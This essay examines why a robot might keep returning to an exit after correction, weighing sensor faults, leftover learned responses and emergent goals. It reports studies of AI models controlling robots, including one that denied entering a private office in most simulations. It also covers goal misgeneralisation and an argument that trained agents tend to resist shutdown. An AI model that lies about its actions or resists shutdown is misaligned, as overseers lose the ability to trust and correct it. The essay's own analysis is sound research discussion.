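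In a closed room, the robot soon runs out of frontiers and stops. If the door is open, the last frontier is in the doorway, because the robot can see the floor there but not much beyond it. It drives to the door from wherever it is, goes round obstacles and continues outside, where nearly everything is unknown.

This robot would find the new door if builders moved the exit, whereas one with a stored route would not. A programmer gave the exploring robot a goal of a kind, which is to fill in the unknown squares on its map, so it heads for the exit only while the outside is missing from that map.

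Erasing the robot's memory would therefore bring the behaviour back. Once the robot has mapped the yard, its exploration program no longer sends it there, but if engineers wipe the map to fix the behaviour, the yard becomes unknown and the doorway a frontier again. Promobot's vague account of its test could describe a mapping exercise, although the company never said the robot was exploring in this way.

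### Light, slopes and wheels

By 1949, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had built two robots in Bristol that steered towards light. According to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, each of these "tortoises" had one light-sensitive cell, one touch contact and two vacuum tubes that switched current between a steering motor and a driving motor. The cell sat directly above the driving wheel and turned with it, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning both. When the cell faced a moderately bright light, the circuit stopped the steering motor and the robot drove towards the light. Whenever the light slipped out of view, the steering motor started again, which corrected the robot's course.

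The tortoise's touch contact could not distinguish a bump from a slope. The shell hung from a rubber mount, and a bump against furniture pushed it sideways and closed the contact. According to Holland, a slope did the same, because gravity pulled the shell to one side. The tortoise therefore reacted to a sloping floor as it would to an obstacle, and a watcher who didn't know about the mount might have concluded that it disliked slopes.

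Walter understood that watching behaviour doesn't always reveal its cause. He considered a creature with only two brain cells and listed seven ways in which they could be active or drive each other. An observer could identify four of them from behaviour alone, but would have to interfere with the system to recognise the other three, in which one cell drove the other or each drove the other. A robot at a door presents the same difficulty, since film of its movements doesn't show whether light, open space or a stored destination is driving the wheels.

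Film can also mislead. A BBC newsreel showed the tortoise Elsie heading straight for her hutch, which contained a charger, and the commentary said that she ran home when her batteries began to fail. Holland analysed the film and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight path. Part of the film also ran at double speed. A separate long-exposure photograph shows that Elsie could find and enter the hutch, but the straight path that made her look purposeful was probably arranged for the camera.

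Valentino Braitenberg, another brain scientist, simplified the idea further in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of his imaginary machines has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp stands to the right, the right sensor receives more light, the left wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns right, towards the lamp. It goes faster as it gets closer. If each sensor is instead wired to the motor on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Braitenberg called the first pattern aggression and the second fear, although only the wiring differs.

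In a dim hall on a summer day, an open door can be the brightest thing in view, and either kind of light-seeker would go to it. A service robot has no obvious use for a light-seeking circuit, but daylight can affect it in another way. Some depth cameras measure distance by projecting a pattern of infra-red light, which strong sunlight makes undetectable. If the software treats the missing measurements as empty space, the sunlit part of the room looks like the safest way forward.

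Glass causes a similar error in laser scanners, which measure distance by timing a reflected beam. Clear glass lets most of the beam through, so the scanner often measures the distance to whatever is behind it, and a closed glass door looks open. The robot drives into the door, its bumper registers a collision, and the software marks an obstacle on the map. But some navigation programs delete an obstacle when a laser beam later passes through that spot, as it does with glass. The door then looks open again, and the robot returns. A robot with this fault could easily make half its contacts at the door, which wandering would not explain, so the robot would look determined.

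The wheels may also be the cause. Many indoor robots steer by turning a left and a right wheel at different speeds. If the wheels are 40 centimetres apart and the left one is 1% larger than the software assumes, the robot will curve to the right when it should drive straight, following a circle with a radius of about 40 metres. After 10 metres it will point 14 degrees too far to the right and be 1.2 metres off its line. If engineers always start it from the same mark, it will reach the same stretch of wall each time, which may contain a door. A worn wheel affects only one robot, whereas glass or daylight should affect every robot with the same sensors and software. If the engineers start the robot facing the opposite way, it will drift towards the opposite side of the room.

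### Gaak leaves the building

A better-documented escape took place at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, northern England, 14 years before the one in Perm. The robot, Gaak, was part of an experiment in which machines did learn, and reporters and later writers attributed its escape to that learning.

Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, led the experiment. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* described the two kinds of wheeled robot in the arena at the start. Six small "prey" gathered energy by resting under bright white lights, which fed their solar panels. Five larger "predators" hunted the prey and drained their batteries. Both kinds used infra-red sensing to tell predators from prey. Computerised "genes" determined when, where and how quickly each robot moved. Staff periodically took half the genes from each of the two robots with the most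 energy and programmed them into another robot, which replaced the weakest.

Higgens (2002), in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, reported that on 19 June Gaak was in a small makeshift paddock outside the arena. Sharkey left it for 15 minutes and returned to find that it had forced its way out, gone down an access slope and passed through the centre's front door. A visitor, Dan Lowthorpe, nearly ran it over at the main entrance to the car park.

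Nobody in the report describes seeing Gaak leave the paddock or the building. People saw it in one place and later in another, and inferred its route. Sharkey said the robots were "becoming more intelligent by the day" and that Gaak's ability to navigate out of the building had surprised everyone. The headline made the stronger claim that Gaak had learned how to escape.

A robot could cover that route without learning anything about it. It could push against a makeshift fence until the fence gave way, and a slope would lead it downhill. Higgens does not say whether Gaak was one of the prey, but if it was, its makers had also built it to look for bright light, and on a June day the front door may well have been the brightest place within reach.

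The robots' training makes it less likely that Gaak learned to escape. According to The Independent, the robots improved when staff passed genes from those that had gathered energy successfully to new ones. Leaving the building earned no energy, so there was no reason for genes that favoured it to spread. If Gaak's genes changed only when someone loaded new ones, it also could not have worked out the route during its 15 minutes alone. It may have learned something more general, such as breaking away from anything that hemmed it in, because prey that escaped from predators kept their energy. In that case the escape was a side effect of training, and bright light or a gap in the fence is not enough to explain it.

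Later versions made the route sound more like a search. *Escape of the Gaak*, a University of Oxford blog post on the ethics of war, describes Gaak as a predator that found a barrier, navigated along it to a gap, moved through and crossed a car park to the M1 motorway. The 2002 report mentions neither a gap nor a motorway. If Gaak was a predator, the white lights would not have drawn it, although the infra-red in sunlight might have confused its sensors. Learning machines may be unpredictable, as the post concludes, but Gaak is a poor example, because one of Walter's tortoises might have reached the same car park without learning.

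### The cleaning robot and the full bin

On 2 November 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT put six G2 robots to work for 24 hours in an open convenience store in Shanghai. The G2 has a humanoid upper body and moves on wheels. The company broadcast the whole shift, and by its count the robots completed 1,730 tasks, from greeting customers to making coffee. Two robots failed the final assessment, and one of them had left the shop.

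That robot's job was cleaning. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026), citing the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that the robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route, left the route, went outside and did not return to its position. VietTimes' *1.730 nhiệm vụ trong 24 giờ*, which got the story from ITHome through the American site TechSpot, adds that the bin was blocking the robot's planned path. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), a Hungarian report, says instead that the bin filled up during the night and the robot then rolled out of the shop and wandered off. The report calls this surprisingly human behaviour.

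If the bin stood in the way, the robot had to find another route, and a planner with no data on shop boundaries may choose one through the door. Once the robot was outside, its sensors would detect few of the walls and shelves on its map, so it could lose track of its position and fail to find its way back. Detours were part of the trial, because the evaluators blocked the aisles with a person and a box during the shift to test how the robots handled obstacles.

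If the bin was merely full, an obstacle doesn't explain the exit. A cleaning robot's task planner might have sent it outside to find somewhere to empty the bin. The robot would then have had a purpose in leaving, but one that came from its assigned job. VietTimes reports that AGIBOT was also showing a software platform that connects planning, execution and feedback across its robots. A remote operator could also have driven the robot out. Qubit noted that the event was mainly good advertising for the manufacturer and that nobody had published how many people worked behind the scenes.

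A blocked route is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, but confirming it would require checking the robot's planned path and the commands it received. According to the news reports, the robot left once, so this is not a case of a robot returning to an exit after being corrected.

### When a model misreads the room

Robots controlled by general-purpose AI models can fail in a less mechanical way. These models take in text and images, and engineers have begun using them to steer robots that the models were not specifically built for. Such a model can produce a fluent explanation of why a robot should stay out of a room, then steer the robot into that room because it misinterpreted the camera image.

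In 2025, Butter-Bench, a test in which such models control a real robot, compared them with people who steered the same robot from a computer using the same commands. The people generally did better. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the makers' own summary, reports that the models couldn't maintain basic spatial awareness and often made movements that were far too large. Because the robot and commands were the same, the difference came from how the models interpreted what the robot sensed and decided what to do.

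Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, studied how such misunderstandings affect a model's conduct. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested the five latest generally available Claude models. They presented six everyday scenarios both as hypothetical questions, which the model answered in text, and as simulations in which it controlled a robot.

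The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse when controlling the robot. The researchers say this is because the models often failed to understand their environment. The model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model can refuse to do this only if it recognises the knife and the toddler, so a failure to recognise them could look like malice or complete indifference to anyone watching the robot. A written question names both, whereas the model has to identify them for itself in a camera image.

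The comparison is useful because the same model takes both tests. If it had a settled disposition to endanger children, its text answers would probably show some sign of it too. That inference has limits, since a written dilemma also makes it obvious that safety is at issue, and a model may be more careful when it notices that. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures and say that the results don't reflect real-world rates, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often household robots running Haiku 5.5 would bring knives to toddlers.

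Experiments with other models also produced harm without any sign of a harmful aim. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes five tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out with a real robot arm, one trial each. In one task, the model had to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue. In another, it had to carry a cup of water along a path that passed over such a module. The instructions didn't mention a risk, so only the camera images could have revealed it, and the model went ahead both times. *LEASH* (2026), which tests a safety system for robots, found that part of the harm caused by two models, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, came from unstable motion. Grok 4.7 planned paths that kept a drink away from a laptop, but it hit the tabletop and the robot's own wrist camera.

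Both studies also contain failures that poor perception cannot explain. In the other three tasks with the robot arm, the instructions were offensive, and the model drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity as requested. In some of the *LEASH* simulations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy it had received. Each error therefore has to be judged separately, since a model that often misreads rooms may not have misread this one.

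Perception is also improving, at least for navigation. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis tested nine leading models on a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse, where they had to get round packages without moving them. The same models did very badly with laundry and put only five dishes in a rack in 90 trials. If a robot running one of these models kept leaving a room, its engineers could no longer assume that it was lost.

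One of the nine was Claude Fable 5.1, which also produced the result that the artefact reading has most trouble explaining. In one scenario tested by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the robot could enter a private office. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered it although it knew or suspected that it had. Misperception may well explain how the robot got into the office. The full marks in the warehouse don't rule this out, because a model can steer round packages without recognising that a room is private.

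In these 62 runs, the model's denial contradicted what it knew or suspected, so it was not an honest mistake caused by failing to notice the office. The figure includes both outright lies and cases in which the model hid its doubts, which are clearly less serious. Neither shows that the model set out to enter the office, since people also deny things they did by accident. But a better camera would not be enough to stop these denials, because the model already had some idea of where the robot had been.

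## The leftover-policy reading: learned behaviour that survives correction

A robot with perfect sensors may still go back to an exit because a correction missed some of its old learned responses. On this reading, each response links a situation to a movement, and enough of the old ones remain to take the robot to the exit without it pursuing anything.

The best argument for this reading is that engineers tend to correct a fault where they notice it. They see a robot roll up to an open door and penalise what it does there. They are less likely to penalise the turn it took ten metres earlier, which looked harmless. But if that turn brings the robot to the door, it will probably make the same turn tomorrow. The learned turn is enough to explain the robot's return, without a hidden aim or a broken part.

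### Five cells and a door

A very small example shows how a correction can succeed and still leave the problem in place. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a door at the right-hand end of cell 5. In each cell the robot can move left or right. Its policy is a table with one number for each cell, the robot's preference for moving right. The software turns a preference p into a probability:

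P(right) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵖ)

A preference of 0 gives an even chance of moving right, 4 gives 98.2% and −4 gives 1.8%.

Suppose the engineers once rewarded the robot for leaving, perhaps because its charger was outside, and training raised its preference for moving right to 4 in every cell. Now they want it to stay inside. They put the robot in cell 5, subtract points whenever it moves right, and repeat this until the preference there is −4. Each trial ends after one move, so this retraining changes only the entry for cell 5.

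| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving right before the correction | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Chance of moving right after the correction | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 1.8% |

When the engineers test the robot in cell 5, beside the door, it turns away 98 times out of 100. The next day they start it in cell 1. The chance that it drives straight to cell 5 is 0.982⁴, or about 93%. There it nearly always turns back, but in cell 4 the old response sends it back to the right. It keeps moving between these two cells and reaches cell 5 on roughly every second move. Each time, it has a 1.8% chance of going through the door, so the chance that it gets out within 100 arrivals is about 84%.

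The table contains no entry for the outside and no value for leaving. Still, someone who watched the robot hover at the door, turn away repeatedly, and finally leave would naturally say that it was trying to escape and that punishment had only made it more careful.

Under some training procedures, the correction would spread beyond cell 5. Many procedures store an estimate of future reward for each move and calculate it partly from the estimate for the next cell. If the door was worth 1 point and each step of delay takes off 10%, moving right is worth 1 in cell 5, 0.9 in cell 4 and 0.81 in cell 3. These estimates can fall once the door loses its value. In a simple version, though, the estimate for cell 4 changes only when the robot moves from cell 4 again during training, which never happens if every correction starts in cell 5 and ends after one move. Training along the whole corridor would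 gradually remove the reason to go right.

### When the weights are shared

A robot with a camera can't keep a separate entry for every situation, because it almost never gets exactly the same image twice. A neural network instead calculates its response from features of the image, using the same weights for all images. A penalty in one place therefore changes what the robot does elsewhere, and can correct its behaviour there too.

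How far the correction spreads depends on which features the places share. Suppose the preference for moving right in each of the five cells is the sum of two parts, one from a feature that all the cells share, such as grey walls, and one from a feature found only in that cell, such as a poster. Standard training changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength. If the two features are equally strong, lowering the preference in cell 5 from 4 to −4 removes 4 from each part. The other cells share only the grey-wall part, so their preference falls from 4 to 0, and the robot no longer favours the door from there.

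An open doorway may be a much stronger feature than grey walls. If it is three times as strong, the shared part loses only 0.8 and the doorway's part loses the other 7.2. The preference in the other cells is still 3.2, so the robot moves right there 96% of the time. This network behaves almost like the table, even though all five cells share a weight.

Engineers also have a reason to keep a correction narrow. If a penalty at one door lowers the robot's preference for moving down corridors in general, the robot may stop doing its job. But a correction narrow enough to preserve the robot's other skills could also preserve its route to the exit.

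### Preferences that outlast a second round of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of earlier training in over 100 simulated agents. Each agent received an image of an eight-by-eight maze with randomly placed walls and moved through it. It earned 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape and lost 0.1 for each move that did not reach it. A run ended after 200 moves if the agent had not reached the object.

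The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave them another 96 agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million moves. In the test, they put every agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training, and ran each pair 100 times.

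The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had not prepared them for such a choice. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back for testing. In about 90% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

A second stage of training did not erase the effects of the first. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern. Shapes generally had more influence than colours. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

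The result changed when the two objects shared a feature. If an agent first learned to go to a red object and then trained on a red cross, the second stage mainly strengthened its preference for red. The agent came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young devised a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. The network has 4.8 million weights, but the method represents its preferences with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value to the agent is

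v = φ · Sw

where w is the list of ten numbers and φ marks which colour and shape the object has. The matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. In a maze with one object, the agent's chance of reaching it is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), the same curve as in the corridor.

The method then simulates training. It raises the value of the current goal until it reaches 1/τ, where the constant τ allows for the fact that real agents pursue their goals imperfectly. For a stage with a single object, the end result is approximately

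w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The change depends entirely on φ, the features of the object in the current stage. Other features change in value only if S links them to φ. Otherwise, they keep whatever value they gained earlier.

In a simplified case, all features start at 0 and learn at the same speed without affecting each other, and training continues until the goal is worth 1. Training on a blue diamond raises blue and diamond to 0.5 each. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 0.5 each but leaves blue and diamond unchanged, so the old goal is still worth as much as the new one.

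Now suppose the first object is a red diamond. When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training adds 0.25 to each of its features, leaving red at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. The red diamond is now worth 1.25, more than the red cross the agent has just trained on, which is worth 1. In the same way, engineers could make an old exit more attractive to a robot without noticing, if they retrain the robot to go to a storeroom with a green sign over the door and the exit has a green sign too.

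To test the method more widely, the researchers trained agents on another 190 sequences, many in mazes with a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents. The method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it scored 87.1%.

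These results only partly support the leftover reading. In the experiments that showed persistence, the first object was absent from the second stage, so the agent was never penalized for going to it. Promobot's engineers, by contrast, supposedly tried to remove IR77's preference. This difference should matter, because when the simulation includes a distractor, training also lowers the value of the distractor's features. Engineers should therefore have more success if the old exit is in view during retraining and the robot loses points by approaching it.

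The agents also found their way through mazes they had never encountered, so what survived may have been a goal rather than a set of movements. All of them used the same kind of network and training algorithm, with only one run for each sequence, so a wheeled robot in a real building might forget more or less than they did.

### The rat and the lever

Psychologists have long faced a similar question about animals. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it values the food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the movement. The rat behaves the same way in either case until the food loses its value.

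Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for and the other to dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) later explained, in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, that the rats worked for sucrose pellets and that an injection of lithium chloride made them ill after eating.

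Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it produced no food, an arrangement psychologists call *extinction*. This kept them from learning during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. The rats that had come to dislike the lever food pressed less than the others. Illness alone could not explain this, because both groups had been ill, and a further test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats' pressing evidently depended on how much they now valued the food.

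In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. With the extra practice, their pressing had become a *habit*, a response that the situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is now worth. The corridor robot's responses are habits in this sense from the first day, because they can't depend on outcomes that its table doesn't store.

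Later results in rats are less consistent. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of studies that found the same effect of overtraining. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many other studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Mark Bouton's review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was on and still pressed less for devalued food after as many as 66 sessions. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) reports that rats responded to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16, though each group had only 10 or 11 rats. Insensitivity to devaluation may therefore also be a sign that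 an animal has barely begun to learn.

Balleine and colleagues ran the experiment most like the corridor case. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a drink. After a session with sugar water, the researchers made half the rats ill immediately and the other half six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, with no drink available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often.

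As in the corridor, the change affected the step next to the outcome but not the earlier one. However, when the two actions produced sugar water again in a later session, the rats that disliked it soon cut back on both. The researchers attribute the difference to two ways an outcome's value affects action, and the corridor robot lacks at least one of them. Still, in both cases the earlier step changes once training runs through the whole sequence.

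### Practice without habit in people

The effect of overtraining has been much harder to demonstrate in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that after three days of pressing keys for snacks, people tended to keep pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas after one day they were more likely to ease off. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that five later attempts to show such an effect all failed.

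In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had 2 practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. On average, the students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% and to the other signal by 2%. Longer practice made no reliable difference. The same was true when the researchers replaced the shock with an unpleasant noise and gave some people 96 trials per signal, and when 43 people earned imaginary coins by pressing keys and some of the coins then lost their value.

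The two remaining experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely. At New York University, people in the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average during training, compared with 1,897 in the one-day group. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the drop was similar in both.

Other researchers have tried to find out what went wrong. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment that used money instead of food, because it is hard to get people to eat until they don't want any more. The experiment found no effect of longer training either, and the paper attributes some apparent habits in earlier work to outcomes that had not really lost their value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which responding begins to prevent the reward, and detected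 no habits.

Some experiments have succeeded in inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game produced stronger habits, though the most engaged players were more likely to remain sensitive to the outcome. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that makes people respond inflexibly within about an hour, but about half the participants had to be excluded in one version and 30% in another.

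The failures in people do little to weaken the leftover reading. A person who practises a key press 8,000 times can still remember what it is for and decide to stop, while the corridor robot has no mechanism for making that decision. But the failures are a reason not to assume that a robot's behaviour becomes harder to change the longer it trains. A robot that has practised in many different rooms may adapt to change better than one that has trained for a single afternoon in one room.

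### Back in the old room

Extinction can make a response disappear without erasing it. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food in one box, then moved them to a second box with a different smell and floor, where pressing produced nothing and the rats stopped. When the rats returned to the first box, they started pressing again, although the lever still produced no food. This return of a response after a change of surroundings is called *renewal*. The researchers also found a weaker form of it when they moved rats to an unfamiliar box.

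The usual explanation is that the rat keeps what it first learned and also learns that pressing doesn't work here. The new learning depends more on the surroundings than the old does, so a rat that seems to have given up pressing may have done so only in one place.

A robot's engineers could easily produce a similar effect. Suppose they retrain the robot in a workshop, in front of a practice door, until it turns away every time, and then send it back to the shopping centre. The training images all contained workshop lights, workbenches and perhaps an engineer. If the network's new response depends partly on those features, it will be weaker in the shopping centre, and the robot may head for the door again. The network needn't store two memories for this to happen, though the rat may. It is enough that the correction mostly changed the network's response to features that the shopping centre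 lacks.

Renewal would explain why a robot passes every test after a correction and then fails at work, but not why a robot would keep heading for the exit in the room where the engineers had retrained it. Kivokurtsev did not say where the changes to IR77 took place.

### Reaching for a bottle that has gone

Learned responses are easier to see in robot arms than in wheeled robots, because researchers can move an object on a table and watch where the hand goes. Many recent arms run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

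Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, objected that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in very small changes to where objects start. A model could score well by repeating memorised movements, so the researchers made larger changes.

When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they moved an object, the gripper went towards the object's old position. The arm made almost the same movement even when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

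The success rates are consistent with these observations of individual runs. The models scored above 90% on the standard tasks and close to zero after the researchers moved the objects. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while the stronger pi0.5 still worked up to about 0.4. On one group of tasks, pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, and the other two scored 0.

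An arm that reaches for a missing bottle may have failed to detect that the bottle was gone, so the error may be partly one of perception. That explanation is less convincing for the trials in which the model received random letters as its instruction, because the familiar scene was enough to trigger the familiar movement.

In other tests, results varied widely with the model and the change. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven things, including the layout of the objects and the arm's starting posture. OpenVLA succeeded in 28.5% of tasks with a new layout and 3.5% with a new starting posture. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 74.2% and 31.9%, respectively. Both did worse with a new starting posture than with rearranged objects, as one would expect if each movement depended on starting from the usual position.

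Newer policies have largely overcome that weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents one that scored 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks, 87.8% across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, and 96.2% with new starting postures. These results are self-reported, and the paper acknowledges that large rearrangements of a scene remain a problem. It also reports that pi0.5 scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, far above its 38% on Zhou's moved objects, so a model's apparent robustness can depend on the test.

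It also helps to know how good a policy was to begin with. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures each policy against its own score on unchanged tasks. Without that baseline, a robot arm that drops every object could be mistaken for one that keeps repeating learned behaviour.

None of these tests included a correction. They show learned movements continuing after the world changes, but a robot that returns to an exit after retraining must also keep those movements through a change to its policy. The tests do remove one doubt about the leftover reading, because they show that a capable modern network can repeat an old movement towards something that is no longer there, as several did in 2025.

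### What further correction should do

If a robot's returns are leftovers, further correction should reduce them bit by bit. Suppose the engineers now also penalise moving right in cell 4 of the corridor. The robot will shuttle between cells 3 and 4, turning back one cell earlier than before. Each time it reaches cell 4, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting out. Another correction in cell 3 moves the turning point back again. In a real building the turning point would move less regularly, because a network's responses overlap, but retraining along the whole approach should work much better than adding penalties at the door.

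If the robot is following a leftover policy, it should also head for the exit from places its training covered and do no better than a wandering robot from places it did not. An engineer could test this by starting it in a side room it has never entered, with the exit out of view. If it drives to the exit by a sensible route, a memorised sequence of movements is a poor explanation.

However, a network may have learned something broader than a sequence. After training in dozens of buildings, it may steer the robot towards any doorway. Such a robot would find a new door after builders moved the old one, even from many unfamiliar places, but its behaviour could still be a leftover response to doorways. It would count against this explanation if, without any new training, the robot drove away from an open door because the only way out now lay in another direction, or stopped going to the exit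 once leaving no longer achieved anything.

The leftover-policy reading also needs evidence that earlier training would have taught the robot to go to the exit. Without that evidence, "leftover" could describe any unexplained behaviour. The engineers could load the policy from before the first correction and check whether it sends the robot to the exit from the same places. If it does not, the behaviour began later and is not left over. No report gives this evidence for IR77.

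Replacing the robot's network with a new one that keeps none of the old weights would remove the old responses, but they could come back through the training data. Engineers often train the next network on recordings of a robot's earlier runs, and if those recordings show the robot driving to the door, the new network will learn to drive there too.

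## The emergent-goal reading: an objective the robot acquired in training

A robot could keep returning to the exit even after engineers replace its network with one trained without any recordings of the old robot. This can happen when the training itself favours leaving. A robot that learns by trial and error gets a score, and a policy with an unintended goal can sometimes score as well as the one its designers wanted. If the engineers keep the same rooms and scoring, the new network may well acquire the same unintended goal.

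An emergent goal would also explain flexible behaviour better than the other readings. A robot with the goal of getting outside could reach the exit from unfamiliar rooms, take the back stairs when a crate blocked the corridor, and try another door when someone locked the first. Penalties at one door might teach it only to avoid that door. Researchers have trained simulated agents that skilfully pursue unintended goals in this way, though nobody has shown that IR77 pursued one.

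### How exploring could turn into leaving

Suppose engineers want a robot that maps buildings, and they train it in thousands of simulated rooms. Each run starts in a room that is already on the robot's map, with one door open onto an unmapped corridor. When the robot maps its first square metre of new ground, the training program gives it 1 point, minus 0.01 for each second it took, and ends the run.

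The room contains nothing new, so the robot scores highest by driving out as fast as it can. The door is in a different place each time, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route and has to learn to find the door from anywhere and get round the furniture. The scoring is correct, since only new ground earns the point. But a robot whose goal was to get outside would make the same moves in all of these rooms as one whose goal was to reach new ground. Their behaviour would differ only in situations that training left out.

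| What the robot pursues | Training: mapped room, unmapped corridor | New: mapped corridor, unmapped alcove in the room | New: robot outside, everything mapped, door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping new ground | Goes to the door | Goes to the alcove | Has no reason to move |
| Being outside | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Has no reason to move |
| Going through open doorways | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Goes back in |

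Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call such a collection of possible goals the *training-compatible goal set*. Let S be the situations the robot encountered in training, and let π(s) be what the trained robot does in situation s. The set is then

G = {θ : for every s in S, π(s) has the highest expected reward under θ}

where θ is any way of assigning rewards to situations. In other words, a goal belongs to the set if everything the trained robot does in those situations is the best thing to do for that goal. All three goals in the table belong to it, and so do countless others that differ only in how they value places the robot never reached.

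Retraining changes which goals fit the robot's training, but some troublesome ones may still fit. Suppose the engineers retrain the robot in front of the east door and subtract points whenever it goes through. Both "stay inside" and "get outside, but not by the east door" fit the new training. If the robot has acquired the second goal, it will pass every test at the east door and leave as soon as someone opens the west one.

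Krakovna and Kramar used the set to argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid being switched off. In a new situation, a robot might be able to either switch off or keep returning to any of nine places. A goal favours switching off only if it values the off state more than each of the nine places, because the robot can visit a place repeatedly but reaches the off state only once. Swapping the value of the off state with the value of one place produces another goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. There are nine such swaps, so goals that favour staying on outnumber goals that favour switching off by at least nine to one.

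This result depends on assumptions that a real robot may not meet. The agent must have learned a goal, which is the point in dispute. It must also give enough weight to the distant future, and every goal in the set must be equally likely. The agent must also have no way back to the situations it encountered in training, whereas a robot at an exit can usually turn round and re-enter the room.

Training probably favours some goals over others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect unintended goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, perhaps because they depend on simpler features or provide reward more often. A robot can recognise a doorway from a single camera image, but to recognise new ground it must compare the image with its map. The exploring robot might therefore learn to pursue doors first, and would then have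 no reason in training to learn anything else.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

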